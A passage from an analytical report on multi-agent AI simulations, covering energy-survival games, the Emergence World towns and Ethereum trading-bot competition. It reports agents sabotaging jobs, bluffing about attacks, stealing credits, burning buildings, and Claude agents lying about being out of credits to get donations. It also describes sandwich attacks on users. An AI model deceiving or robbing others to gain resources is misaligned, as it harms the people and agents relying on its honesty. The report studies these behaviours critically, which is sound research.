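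Size is also only a rough measure of capability. All five models are much smaller than the leading models of 2026, and they come from different developers. The cleanest comparison is between Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, which belong to the same family, and the smaller model did far better.

### Fewer jobs and a chance to sabotage

In the competitive setting, the three small models still survived every round when the number of jobs was cut from 12 to six. Qwen3-8B's survival fell from 14.0 rounds to 9.2, while Qwen3.5-9B's rose from 5.2 to 7.2. Both changes are small compared with the variation between runs.

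This scarcity was mild. Each agent could attempt only one job a round, so six jobs were enough for all five agents, and the surplus grew after the larger models shut down. Four jobs or fewer would have left at least one of the five without a job. Agents chose the same job more often, 17.2 times a run instead of 12.8, but they used less energy deciding, perhaps because they had fewer jobs to consider.

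In a separate version, agents could sabotage a job so that anyone who solved it earned nothing. Sabotage used up ten units of energy and the agent's turn. Only Qwen3-8B chose it, four times, all in the competitive setting.

The rarity of sabotage is weak evidence of the agents' good character, because they had almost no reason to choose it. A saboteur took nothing from its victim and gave up its own chance to earn. The other agents had 11 other jobs to choose from. In Gathering, by contrast, an agent that removed its rival could collect the rival's apples. It is more revealing that the agents almost never chose sabotage over sitting out a round, since sabotage used no more energy than doing nothing. But their goal was to have as much energy as possible, not more than the others, so harming others out of spite would not have helped them reach it.

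Agents could compete more subtly by talking to each other. In the competitive setting, they more often advised several others to attempt the same job while choosing a different one themselves. If the others had followed this advice, they would have had to split the reward. Some agents also asked for donations.

On the whole, though, discussion helped agents avoid choosing the same job. Without it, these overlaps rose from 12.8 to 21 a run. But discussion also used tokens. Removing it let both Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B last longer, for an average of 27.2 and 15.6 rounds respectively, so for the agents closest to failure, coordination used more energy than it saved.

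### Donations that sank the donor

In the cooperative setting, Hansen and colleagues changed the goal to maximising the total energy of all agents. Agents that had never donated now did so often. Gemma4-E4B used 29 per cent of its turns to donate, and almost all the donations went to the two larger models.

| Model | Rounds active when competing | Rounds active when cooperating | Runs in which it shut down when cooperating |
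|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30 | 23.8 | 40% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 30 | 30 | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30 | 28.8 | 20% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 19.2 | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 | 10.4 | 100% |

The larger models lasted longer, but two of the small ones now sometimes gave away so much that they shut down. In total, the group was active for 112 of a possible 150 agent-rounds when cooperating and 109 when competing, so the donations mostly changed which agents failed.

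The donations also worked against the goal the agents had been given. Qwen3.5-9B earned only 0.36 units for each unit it spent in this setting, so the group got back only 36 of every 100 units donated to it. The group would have had more energy if the donors had left it switched off. It is unclear whether the donors misjudged this or treated a shut-down colleague as an emergency. When there was no surcharge for size and no agents shut down, none donated.

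Hansen and colleagues ran only five simulations in each setting, and they warn that different wording could change how the agents behave. The broad result about the larger models held in every run of the main version, but the smaller differences between settings may not replicate.

### Announcing attacks, truthfully or not

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) combines fighting with overuse of a shared resource. Twenty agents running on GPT-5 mini play for up to 40 turns, and each can attack only its neighbours in a network, about five on average. Agents own blocks of polluting industry, clean industry and military force. They also share a biosphere, and if it runs out, everyone loses.

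An attacker wins if it has more military blocks than its target. Each side then loses as many military blocks as the target had, and the attacker can take up to one industrial block for each military block it has left. For example, an attacker with eight military blocks can take up to three industrial blocks from a target with five military blocks, but up to seven from a target with one. Military blocks therefore protect their owner even when it has too few to prevent defeat, because they reduce how much the attacker can take.

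Weapons can also contribute to overuse. Polluting industry depletes the biosphere every turn, and so does any military force that exceeds an agent's clean industry. An agent with ten clean blocks can have ten military blocks without depleting the biosphere, but an arms race beyond that point harms everyone. Bhandary and colleagues also falsely told the agents that clean industry could restore the biosphere.

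Letting agents see their neighbours' blocks almost tripled the number of attacks, the opposite of what one would expect from the bargaining models. But these agents could not offer transfers, so knowing others' strength mostly helped them identify whom they could rob.

Collapses did not increase with attacks. Without this information, 39 of 48 runs ended with the biosphere exhausted. With it, the average share of the biosphere left at the end rose from 3.5 to 22.6 per cent.

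Bhandary and colleagues then let agents announce whom they planned to attack next, if anyone.

| | Without announcements | With announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the biosphere ran out | 40% | 7% |
| Biosphere left at the end | 26% | 42% |
| Attacks per run | 303 | 334 |
| Agents still in the game at the end | 65% | 35% |

Communication therefore preserved the shared resource but did not bring peace. About seven of the 20 agents survived to the end, instead of 13. The two results may be connected, as they were among the apple gatherers, because fewer agents were left to deplete the biosphere. Bhandary and colleagues label most of these runs "coexistence" because more than one agent reached the final turn, even though the society had eliminated about two thirds of its members.

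The fall in the last row is probably somewhat exaggerated. The 65 per cent survival rate in the runs without announcements must include agents still standing when the biosphere ran out, even though everyone loses at that point. If those agents counted as eliminated, the rate could be no higher than 60 per cent. Runs that collapse also end early, which leaves agents less time to eliminate one another. The 334 attacks may therefore be spread over more turns than the 303.

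Agents did something other than what they had announced in 44 per cent of cases when the prompt did not mention lying and in 65 per cent when it allowed lying. The most common mismatches were threatening an attack that never came and announcing one target but attacking another. Only 0.4 to 2 per cent of announcements were promises of peace followed by an attack.

Bhandary and colleagues count every mismatch between an agent's announced plan and its action as a lie, which is too strict. An agent announces its plan a turn in advance, and before it acts, its target may have armed itself or a weaker one may have appeared. Some of the 44 per cent are therefore probably changes of plan. The low figure for broken promises may understate how often agents broke their word, because it is a share of all announcements. If agents rarely promised peace, they may have broken a larger share of the promises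 they did make.

When agents were allowed to lie, there were more attacks, about 345 a run instead of 312 to 321, but also more survivors. Bluffs may have deterred some attackers, but the experiment does not show this directly. Showing agents how truthful each neighbour had been reduced the share of runs that ended in collapse from 13 per cent to zero and made broken promises of peace rarer. It hardly changed the number of attacks or the overall rate of mismatches.

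Agents also behaved differently when told how much of the biosphere remained. When it was large, they used more of it, leaving 57 per cent at the end instead of 73 per cent. When it was small, they attacked less, 223 times a run instead of 284, but all of those runs still ended in collapse.

This experiment's main weakness is that it gave agents few alternatives to fighting. They could announce an attack but could not propose a treaty, pay a neighbour to leave them alone or form an alliance. The experiment also tested only one model. Longer simulations, in which agents can vote and make laws, give them more ways to settle a dispute.

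### When agents attack

Scarcity poorly explains when agents in these simulations turned violent. In Dai and colleagues' simulation, agents that could easily have fed themselves robbed one another, while the larger models in Hansen and colleagues' simulation ran out of energy while doing almost no harm.

*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026) varied scarcity more directly, by changing how much food each agent had to eat per turn. The sixteen agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and could gather food, trade or attack.

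| Food eaten per turn | Attacks | Trades | Turns played | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (two runs) | 76 and 85 | 11 and 12 | 60 | 3 and 4 |
| 4 | 63 | 12 | 60 | 2 |
| 5 | 61 | 29 | 60 | 2 |
| 6 | 39 | 16 | 58 | 1 |
| 7 | 19 | 8 | 20 | 1 |

Agents made the most attacks in the easiest setting, where food lasted longest. They made fewer in harsher settings, in large part because they died sooner and had less time to fight. Hunger made them only a little less violent, with attacks falling from about 12 or 13 per cent of all actions in the easiest setting to 9 per cent in the harshest. Trade peaked between these extremes, where agents needed one another's goods and still lived long enough to exchange them.

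In another run, agents ate as little as in the easiest setting but competed to reproduce, which required a willing partner. They could also send messages. No agent attacked another in 40 turns. The difference may arise because an agent that kills a possible partner loses a chance to reproduce, but Pasichnyk's single run on a smaller map is not enough to confirm this.

The results fit better with what an attacker stood to gain. Agents fought often where a successful attack brought them food, land or industry, and hardly ever where it brought them nothing. The apple gatherers followed the same pattern. But the experiments also differ in their models, goals and rules, so the comparison is only suggestive. A simple test would let a saboteur keep the reward from the job it sabotages. If the agents still refrained, that would be stronger evidence that their restraint doesn't depend on having nothing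 to gain.

Some agents also do not attack even when they could benefit. In the test without food, five of the eight models never attacked, although a kill could have doubled their remaining time. An agent's response to such an opportunity depends on its training and its prompt, and the prompt seems to have more influence as resources run short. The notes about duty and self-interest made a difference of nearly 90 percentage points among Rehm's voters on the smallest lake, but no more than nine points when fish were plentiful. Scarcity may therefore matter less as a direct cause of violence than because it allows a few words from an agent's owner to determine whether the agent yields or fights.

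## Emergence World: five towns of AI agents over 15 days

In the smaller survival simulations, agents in a dispute could do little except fight or hold back. In the spring of 2026, the New York company Emergence AI ran a 15-day experiment that gave agents many more options. They could talk in private, pay one another, publish complaints and pass laws. The company built five copies of a simulated town and put ten agents in each. The buildings, rules and ten characters were the same in every town, and only the language models behind the characters differed. Four towns each ran on a single model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. The fifth mixed three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents.

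### What the agents needed and what they could take

An agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent dies if it reaches zero. To recharge, it has to go home and spend credits, the town's currency. Each agent starts with three credits. Every few days the agents present their recent achievements and vote on who deserves a grant, so an agent's income depends on what its neighbours think of it. Agents can also give each other credits.

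Agents can also steal credits. One of their more than 120 tools takes everything a nearby agent holds, up to ten credits, and then sends the thief home. The victim learns who did it. Another tool sets a building on fire, which keeps everyone out for four hours, and a third lets an agent punch a neighbour. Unlike wealth in the pillage game, credits do not make an agent better at stealing or at preventing theft. Violence cannot kill directly, because agents die only if they run out of energy or if the others vote to remove them.

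Emergence AI prohibited these acts in the prompt, which described violence as criminal and theft as illegal and risky, and the tool descriptions repeated the warnings. But the same prompt listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to restore "influence", one of four needs that agents had to maintain. Some characters also had instructions that could encourage such acts. The Conflict Mediator was told to "manufacture productive conflict", if necessary through physical confrontation, and the Intel Specialist to "take what you can".

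### Laws without police

Any agent could propose a law, a new tool, a new resident or the removal of a resident. A proposal passed if 70 per cent of all agents supported it, which in a town of ten meant the proposer and six others. A program called the Town Hall Administrator then carried it out. The Administrator never acted on its own initiative, but agents could not refuse its decisions, so seven agents acting together had a central authority that they could use even to remove another agent.

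Apart from possible removal, offenders faced few consequences. Agents could file complaints at a police station, but there were no police officers or judges, and the software did not automatically punish crimes. Agents could obey or ignore new articles in the town's constitution, whereas the laws in Rehm's fishery were enforced automatically. Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, the project's public code page, lists among its research questions whether agents can create, follow and enforce their own laws without external authority. These towns are a reasonable test of that, although the possibility of removal may have restrained some agents.

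### Five outcomes

The table shows the results as Emergence AI announced them, with the number of articles that each town added to its constitution.

| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | New articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0, after about four days | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0, within seven days | 0 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 15 |

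Euronews (2026) and Fortune (2026) reported the experiment mainly through its crime figures. By that measure, the GPT-5-mini town looks almost as peaceful as the Claude town, but all the GPT-5-mini agents died. According to Emergence AI, they failed to take the actions they needed to survive. They also never voted, although proposals were pending. The larger models in Hansen and colleagues' simulation also died out without being attacked.

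### Why one violent town survived

The Gemini and Grok towns were about equally violent. Both averaged about 46 crimes a day, the Gemini town over the full 15 days and the Grok town until its agents died out. Crimes made up 5.3 per cent of all actions in the Gemini town and 4.6 per cent in the Grok town. The amount of crime therefore cannot explain why the Gemini population survived intact and the Grok population did not.

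The researchers had another AI model read every action and flag possible violations, including failed attempts and lies. On the first four dates in the log, it flagged 315 in the Grok town and 131 in the Gemini town. The Gemini town later had several days with more than 100 flags, matching the Grok town's worst day, but nobody there died.

The Grok agents may have been bad at looking after themselves. One held about 15 credits while telling its neighbours that its energy was at zero and begging for a single credit, and it never recharged. Crime could have contributed to the deaths, because an agent needs credits and access to its home, and neighbours could steal its credits and burn its home. Without a cause of death for each agent, it is hard to tell how much poor self-care or crime mattered. The agents also ran on a version of Grok that does not reason before it acts.

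The Gemini town looks much like anarchy in Hirshleifer's sense, with constant fighting that nobody wins. Each attack had little lasting effect because a thief could take at most ten credits, the victim could rob the thief in return, and a burnt building reopened after four hours.

Agents in the Grok town were fighting within hours of the start. One punched another, which hit back at once, and little more than an hour later a third agent committed theft. Half the town had broken the rules by the end of the first day. That does not fit the researchers' view, reported in Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, that agents turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities.

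### The town without crime

The Claude agents passed about a dozen measures on the first day, including a tax on inactivity and a rule that public claims must be testable. Over the whole run they cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98 per cent of the votes were in favour. Emergence AI described this as a rubber stamp, but the voting rule may partly explain the high approval rate. A proposal passed automatically once six agents had joined its proposer in supporting it, and the average proposal received 5.7 votes, so agents with objections may often have arrived too late to vote.

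The Claude agents had committed no crimes that their laws could have stopped, so there is little reason to credit the laws for the peace. The Gemini agents also passed laws, and their crimes kept rising. The Claude agents' laws and restraint both probably reflect how Claude behaves in a setting like this.

The Claude agents did take credits from one another by lying. Typically, an agent told one neighbour after another that it had no credits left and would shut down unless they sent it one, when the credit records showed it still had some. The researchers verified 18 such false pleas in the Claude town, compared with seven in the mixed town, four in the Grok town and three in the Gemini town. The AI classifier had flagged 29 statements in the Claude town, but the other 11 were part of two declared experiments in which agents spread false claims to see how the population would react.

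There were far fewer than 18 separate frauds, because a lie told to five neighbours counts as five. The researchers estimate that all 29 flagged statements came from about six episodes. It is also unclear whether the agents knew that lying was against the rules. Emergence AI lists deception among the explicit prohibitions, but the researchers classed false pleas as questionable acts that break no explicit rule.

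Still, these lies are a weakness in the peace, because agents that cannot tell a false plea from a true one must risk either being cheated or letting a neighbour die. Private information of this kind can also prevent two sides from reaching a bargain. The prompt did show each agent roughly how rich the others were, so an attentive neighbour could have caught some of the lies. The classifier flagged nothing in the Claude town for the first nine days, so the town would have seemed both peaceful and honest in a one-week test.

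### Inequality

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone holds the same amount and approaches 1 if one member of a large group holds everything. At the end of the run, it was 0.48 in the Claude town and 0.51 in the Gemini town. In a town of ten agents, it would be 0.5 if five shared all the credits equally and the other five had none. Despite their similar inequality, the Claude town had no crime and the Gemini town had 683 crimes. This is evidence against inequality as the main cause of the violence, but these are only the final figures, and hundreds of thefts could have changed the distribution of credits during the run.

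The mixed town's Gini coefficient was slightly higher, at 0.59, but it covers only the three survivors, and the maximum for three agents is 0.67. The richest survivor therefore held roughly nine tenths of the three survivors' combined credits. The mixed town also had by far the most voluntary payments, at 4.44 credits per agent per day, compared with 1.40 in the Gemini town and 0.81 in the Claude town. These payments evidently did not prevent crime or extreme inequality.

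### Whether Claude learned crime from its neighbours

The most widely repeated claim about the experiment is that safe agents can learn unsafe norms from their peers. Emergence AI suggested this, writing that Claude agents, which were peaceful among themselves, "adopted coercive tactics" in the mixed town. Donmez (2026), in *Grok-powered AI society collapsed in 4 days in experiment by Emergence AI*, reported that Claude agents there began committing theft, coercion and other misconduct.

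The researchers' breakdown of the mixed town gives a different impression. The last two columns show crimes as a percentage of each model's actions.

| Model | Agents in the mixed town | Crimes there | Rate there | Rate in its own town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3 | 219 | 4.2% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3 | 10 | 0.4% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 5 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 3 | 0.04% | 0% |

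Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 crimes. The two Claude agents, Kade and Lovely, committed three crimes in 8,168 actions. Kade committed all three in a single episode. By the tenth day, Flora had burned Kade's home twice and the public library twice. Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice.

Kade had one criminal episode in 4,122 actions in the mixed town and none in 1,826 actions in the Claude town. On these counts alone, the difference could easily be due to chance. If Kade had offended at the same rate in the Claude town as in the mixed town, it would have had no criminal episodes there about 64 per cent of the time.

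The events of the tenth day are better evidence than the rates, since Kade was plainly reacting to Flora. But Kade was retaliating, and did not go on to rob anyone else. An agent playing tit for tat would have retaliated after the first fire. The retaliation also did not stop Flora, who two days later burned 12 buildings in one day.

The two Claude agents in the mixed town told no confirmed lies, while Gemini agents told ten of the town's 12. Claude may have been more honest there than in the Claude town, but the lies in the Claude town came from so few episodes that two agents could easily have told none by luck.

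### Why the Grok agents calmed down

The Grok agents changed much more. At the crime rate in their own town, they would have committed about 105 crimes in the mixed town, but they committed ten. The researchers attribute the difference to the influence of a mostly law-abiding majority.

The characters Grok played may also have mattered. It played only three of the ten in the mixed town, and none of them was the Conflict Mediator, who was instructed to confront people. This probably explains only part of the fall, because Grok seems to have been violent in other roles as well. When Grok played Kade's character in the Grok town, that character's crime rate was 3.6 per cent, not far below the town's average.

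Another possibility is that violence escalates only when victims retaliate. In the Grok town, a punch led to another punch and then to threats and theft. Suppose that each crime provokes an average of 0.9 further crimes. One initial crime then leads to an average of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 crimes in total. If the victims never retaliate, the total is one. Moving agents among neighbours that do not hit back could therefore cut their crimes to a tenth without changing their willingness to start a fight or retaliate. However, Flora and Mira gave the Grok agents many reasons to retaliate, and the Grok agents seldom did. Separating these explanations would require running the same characters on the same model many times while changing only their neighbours.

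Overall, the models behaved slightly better in the mixed town. If each model had kept the crime rate from its own town, the mixed town would have had about 385 crimes instead of 237. The headlines about corrupted agents were therefore wrong about the overall direction of the change.

Only three agents survived in the mixed town. At least five would have if they had fared as their models did in the single-model towns, since the mixed town had two Claude agents and three Gemini agents, and nobody died in the Claude or Gemini towns. The two Claude agents were apparently among the survivors, since they wrote a welcome letter for a fourth resident that the town planned to add but never did. Mixed populations often did badly in the fishery too.

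Mira's end shows how weak the town's only serious punishment was. The agents voted to remove Mira, which had committed 102 crimes, and the decisive vote was Mira's own. In its diary it called this "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence", according to Emergence AI. aigovernancelead, in *Emergence World*, a newsletter commentary, interpreted the vote as remorse, but the line from the diary could mean several things. In any case, the town removed one of its two worst offenders only with the offender's consent. (Emergence AI does not name the town, but the Claude and Gemini towns lost nobody, and the details fit the mixed one.)

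Crime in the mixed town levelled off towards the end, by which time seven of its agents were dead. Their deaths are a simpler explanation than the one the researchers suggested, which is that the agents may have learned restraint.

### Did the mixed town have 352 crimes or 237?

Newspapers took the figure of 352 from Emergence AI's announcement. The researchers' breakdown by agent, published later, adds up to 237, and the reason for the difference of 115 is unclear.

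The crimes missing from the breakdown may be threats. Emergence AI's code page includes intimidation in its crime indicator, whereas the breakdown is supposed to cover only successful punches, thefts and arson. But Kade's total of three includes one threat, so the breakdown seems to count at least some threats. Fires could account for part of the gap. The breakdown lists 28 acts of arson by Flora, while the researchers' account of Flora's campaign gives 56. Adding the missing 28 would bring the town's total to 265. The announcement may also have included failed attempts, or drawn on a different run. A recount from the full logs could settle this.

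Even if other agents committed all 115 of the missing crimes, Flora and Mira would have committed 61 per cent of the total.

### How much the experiment can show

Emergence AI ran each town several times and says the broad outcome was the same each time, but it published detailed results for only one run of each. The ten agents in a town are also not ten independent tests, because a single punch on the first evening can set off everything that follows. If the other runs really were similar, large differences such as 0 versus 683 are unlikely to be due to chance, but smaller ones, including Claude's three crimes, may well be.

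The researchers chose inexpensive models to limit the cost of running ten agents, each with more than 120 tools, for many days. This may have favoured Claude, because Sonnet is the middle of Anthropic's range, while Flash, Fast and mini are the other companies' lighter versions. Claude's apparent good character may therefore partly reflect greater ability. All four models are now well behind the best ones.

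The design also made crime unusually easy to think of. Agents saw tools for theft and arson, marked with a warning, alongside the ordinary ones, and were told that asserting dominance could meet one of their needs. A real agent would have to work out how to steal from a neighbour, probably without any suggestion from its owner. But all five towns had the same temptations, so these cannot explain why the Claude agents resisted them and the Gemini agents did not.

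Emergence AI has some commercial interest in its conclusion that AI agents need formally verified safety systems. AI Engineer reports that the company licenses agents to customers, and verified code is one of its specialities. But it does not train its own large language models, so it has no obvious reason to favour one of the four models over the others.

As of early December 2026, no independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. Emergence AI planned a second season with stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.4 and a reasoning version of Grok 4.2. *Emergence coverage*, the company's list of press appearances, includes newspaper coverage from mid-September of a study called Emergence World 2. Bloomberg reported in its headline that agents had lied and stolen again in a simulated experiment.

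Most of the other coverage concerned language. ČT24's *AI agenti si při komunikaci tvoří vlastní zkratky, kterým vědci často nerozumí* reports that agents running on American, Chinese and French models began within days to invent expressions that other agents adopted. One agent running on an Anthropic model wrote of a paper "that ate three cold hands", meaning that three independent reviewers had checked it. The longer the agents talked, the harder their conversations became for people to follow. A stranger to such a town might have the same difficulty, and so struggle to tell an offer from a threat.

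## Trading bots on Ethereum

Trading bots have competed for real profits since at least 2017 on Ethereum, a public network for moving digital money and running small programs. Each bot has its own funds and works for its owner. The resource they compete for is a good position in the next block.

### Why the order of transactions is worth money

A blockchain is a record of transactions that thousands of computers keep jointly. New transactions wait in a public queue. About every 12 seconds, one of the computers gathers some of these transactions into a block, puts them in order and adds the block to the record. Each sender offers a fee, and whoever produces the block collects the fees and normally puts the transactions with the highest fees first.

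Ethereum's rules are part of software that the computers' operators choose to run. No single body sets them, and a change takes effect only if enough operators adopt it. The computers reject any payment that the owner of the money has not signed, so a bot cannot simply take another bot's funds, but it can get its own transactions ahead of the other bot's in the queue.

The order of trades matters because some exchanges are programs on the network. Suppose one exchange holds 1,000 tokens and $10,000, and sets its prices so that the product of the two numbers is always 10 million. A buyer who pays $1,000 gets 90.9 tokens, and the next buyer gets only 75.8 for the same amount. If the token is cheaper on another exchange, the first bot to buy it there and sell it on this one makes a profit, and the price difference is gone before later bots can trade on it.

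### Bidding wars

Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2019), in *Flash Boys 2.0*, spent nine months recording the bids that bots made for such opportunities. On 15 November 2018, someone offered to buy a token at ten times its market price, probably because of a typing error. Filling the order was worth 0.79 ether, the network's currency, and two bots made 85 bids for it in less than 14 seconds. A new block ended the auction after about five seconds, when the winner's fee stood at 0.015 ether. Both bots kept bidding, presumably because they had not yet received that block. The winner's last bid was about 0.87 ether, more than the order was worth.

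A losing bot also pays a fee, because the block usually includes its failed transaction. In this case the failed transaction used about 30 per cent as much computation as the successful one.

Suppose bots A and B can each make $100 from the same trade. A offers a fee of $10, B offers $20, and they outbid each other until B has offered $80 and A $90. If the block closes now, A pays $90 and keeps $10, while B pays 30 per cent of its bid, or $24, and gets nothing. Whoever ordered the block collects $114, more than the trade was worth. B has a reason to keep bidding, because it loses $24 if it stops but only $10 if it wins with a bid of $110.

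Most bots did better than this. Across about 139,000 trades, the median winner kept 65 per cent of the revenue, although most winners had no rival. Winners of contested auctions still kept more than half on average.

Nobody knew exactly when a block would close, so bots that raised their bids slowly often still had low bids when it did. The most common software relayed a new bid only if it was at least 12.5 per cent higher than the same bot's last one, and over time the bots' raises settled close to that minimum. A bot that starts at $10 needs 20 raises of 12.5 per cent to pass $100, but only six raises of 50 per cent.

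Daian and colleagues interpret the small raises as a move towards tacit cooperation. In their model, two bots take turns making the smallest possible raise, and if one breaks this pattern, the other bids so high that no profit is left. With Ethereum's timings, neither bot gains by breaking it. However, a bot that wasn't cooperating would also raise its bid as little as possible, so the small raises are weak evidence of cooperation. The bots also kept getting faster, which suggests that they were still competing hard.

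As in Hirshleifer's model, much of the bots' spending only offsets their rivals' spending. The fees go to the block's producer, so they are not lost, but failed transactions take up block space and the extra messages burden the network.

A more serious danger was that miners, as block producers were then known, might rewrite the shared record on which everyone's property depended. In one block from January 2019, a bot made about 100 ether from a single trade, while the standard reward for producing a block was three ether. A miner could have gained by replacing that block with one in which it made the trade itself. Daian and colleagues argued that such profits gave miners a realistic incentive to do this.

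### Exploiting users and other bots

Bots also profit from ordinary users, most often through a sandwich attack. Suppose a user submits an order to spend $1,000 at the exchange described above and expects 90.9 tokens. A bot sees the order in the public queue and buys $1,000 worth of tokens first. The user then gets only 75.8 tokens, and this purchase pushes the price up further. The bot immediately sells its tokens for about $1,180, a gain of $180.

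Weintraub, Torres and colleagues counted just over a million sandwich attacks between May 2020 and March 2022, which they consider a lower bound (*A Flash(bot) in the Pan*, 2022). The attacks break none of the software's rules, since the user signed the order and the bot paid for its place. They are closest to domination, because users cannot strike back and can only hide their orders or trade elsewhere.

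Bots also exploit each other. One can copy a rival's pending trade and offer a higher fee so that the copy goes first. Others lose money to traps that look like easy profits. According to Protos' *Code is Law*, a bot known as JaredFromSubway.eth lost $7.5 million to such a trap.

### Moving the auction off the public network

In 2020 a group of researchers and developers that included Philip Daian founded Flashbots to reduce the damage. They called the profit available from choosing and ordering transactions "MEV", now short for maximal extractable value. Their founding statement, Flashbots' *Frontrunning the MEV Crisis*, warned that private deals between large traders and miners could turn the business into "an insiders' game". Their alternative was a sealed-bid auction open to any bot:

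1. A bot sends Flashbots a bundle, which is a list of transactions in a fixed order, with an offer of payment.
2. Flashbots passes the bundle privately to miners.
3. A miner includes the bundles that pay best. The others never reach the blockchain, so the losing bots pay nothing.

In the $100 example, B would have saved its $24. Bundles also hid a bot's trade from rivals until it was too late to copy. Miners earned more by making a small change to their software, and they could still ignore any bundle. Both sides joined voluntarily. Flashbots reports that miners with more than 84 per cent of Ethereum's computing power had adopted its software by April 2021.

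Weintraub and colleagues estimated that miners using Flashbots had 99.9 per cent of Ethereum's mining power by February 2022, but they counted all of a miner's computing power if it had produced even one Flashbots block that month. Flashbots' own estimate was 74.5 per cent.

Flashbots enforced the auction's rules. Miners and bots had to apply to join, and Flashbots permanently banned any miner that altered a bundle. But it could exclude them only from the auction, not from Ethereum, so its power depended on the auction being worth more to them than cheating.

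Sealed bids also changed who profited. Daian and colleagues had predicted that bots in a sealed-bid auction would offer almost the whole profit, because a bot that can't see its rival's bid can't answer with a small raise. This makes a tacit truce much harder to keep. Consistent with this prediction, Weintraub and colleagues found that powerful miners earned more than twice as much as before, while the bots' owners earned less.

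The auction removed most of the failed attempts from Ethereum's blocks. *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* (2025) found that speculative attempts were still largely negligible in those blocks. It is less clear that the auction made ordinary transactions cheaper. Fees fell sharply in April 2021, as miners were joining the auction, but began to rise again that September, even though nearly all of the large miners were still taking part.

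The auction also did not stop bots from exploiting users. Nearly half of the sandwich attacks that Weintraub and colleagues counted went through Flashbots, although it operated for only about 13 of the 23 months they studied. Flashbots later let users submit their own orders privately.

### The builders who took over

Mining was concentrated before the auction and remained so afterwards. Two miners produced more than 90 per cent of Flashbots blocks. In September 2022, Ethereum replaced miners with validators, which put down a deposit and take turns proposing blocks. Flashbots released MEV-Boost, software that lets validators buy complete blocks from specialised builders. Öz, Sui and colleagues found that about 90 per cent of all blocks came through this market and that three builders made 80 per cent of them between October 2023 and March 2024.

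Anyone may build blocks on Ethereum, but the market depends heavily on a few firms that decide the order of transactions. This concentration tends to reinforce itself. A builder that receives the most valuable transactions can bid more for the right to supply the next block, and winning more often makes it more attractive to the senders of such transactions. Coin Metrics' *Transaction Priority & Block Building on Ethereum* reports that only two builders, Titan and BuilderNet, had a day in 2026 on which their blocks were worth more than 500 ether. Flashbots launched BuilderNet in 2024 with two other companies to share the work of building blocks.

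### Spam on cheaper networks

Secondary networks called rollups process transactions more cheaply and store the results on Ethereum. Many of them hide pending transactions, which protects users from sandwich attacks but also prevents bots from seeing opportunities in advance. The bots instead send large numbers of transactions that check prices at the last moment and trade only if they find a profit.

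Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* examined one bot that failed about 350 times for every success on Base, one of the largest of these networks. For each success, the bot used as much computation as nearly four full Ethereum blocks. Base nearly doubled its capacity between November 2024 and February 2025, and spam from such bots took up almost all of the increase. Spam used more than half of all computation on several networks, including OP Mainnet, where it used about 57 per cent but accounted for only 9 per cent of the fees. Two operators were responsible for more than 80 per cent of the spam on Base.

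Flashbots sells auctions as the remedy, so it benefits if the problem looks large. But *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* also found that speculative bots used more than half of the computation on Base and OP Mainnet in early 2025. It estimated that they paid just under a quarter of the fees, a somewhat larger share than Flashbots reported.

The spam is a form of overuse, like the crowding in Johnson's experiment. Wang, Saraf and colleagues (2026), in *Blockspace Under Pressure*, explain why cheap attempts attract so many. Suppose an opportunity worth *r* appears at a random point in a block and the first attempt after it takes the profit. If there are *S* attempts, the chance that all of them come too early is 1/(*S* + 1), so each can expect to earn *r*/(*S* + 1). Bots keep adding attempts until this equals the fee *c*, which gives

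*S* = *r*/*c* − 1

An opportunity worth $1 attracts 99 attempts when the fee is one cent and 19 when it is five cents. The bots spend a total of 99 cents in the first case and 95 cents in the second. The higher fee removes four fifths of the load on the network but does not make the bots better off.

Base introduced a minimum fee in December 2025 and raised it 25-fold by the end of February 2026. In the first 13 days of the fee, spam fell by 40 per cent while other activity rose by 9 per cent. Spam rebounded in January and early February, but from March to June it mostly stayed below 10 per cent of Base's computation, compared with more than half in early 2025. Arbitrum, another secondary network, doubled its minimum fee in January 2026, and the share of spam there fell only from 22 to 20 per cent.

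Changing the order of transactions did less to reduce failed transactions than raising the price. In July 2025, Base began dividing each two-second block into much shorter pieces, which left less room for bots that checked many exchanges at once. Wu and Öz found in *To Wait or To Probe* that most of these bots disappeared, but those that remained or joined each sent more than four times as many failed transactions, so the total hardly changed. From June 2025 to February 2026, all arbitrage bots on Base made 21 million successful trades and 986 million failed attempts. The successful trades used 1.3 per cent of the network's computation and the failed attempts used 20.9 per cent.

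Base could set a minimum fee, and so charge its bots more, because its operator decides the rules for everyone who uses it. In this respect Base has a central authority. Ethereum's main network has no such authority, so Flashbots had to offer miners and bots something they preferred to open bidding.

### The Peraire-Bueno case

Ethereum's users still live under states, and a court could in principle punish conduct that the software allows. The first US criminal case about MEV tested this. Prosecutors accused two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, of taking about $25 million from sandwich bots in 12 seconds in April 2023. BTC-ECHO's *Ethereum* and UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in $25M Ethereum case* (2026) describe how the scheme worked:

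1. The brothers placed eight bait orders in the public queue when their own validator was about to propose a block. Sandwich bots planned to buy the same tokens first and sell them afterwards.
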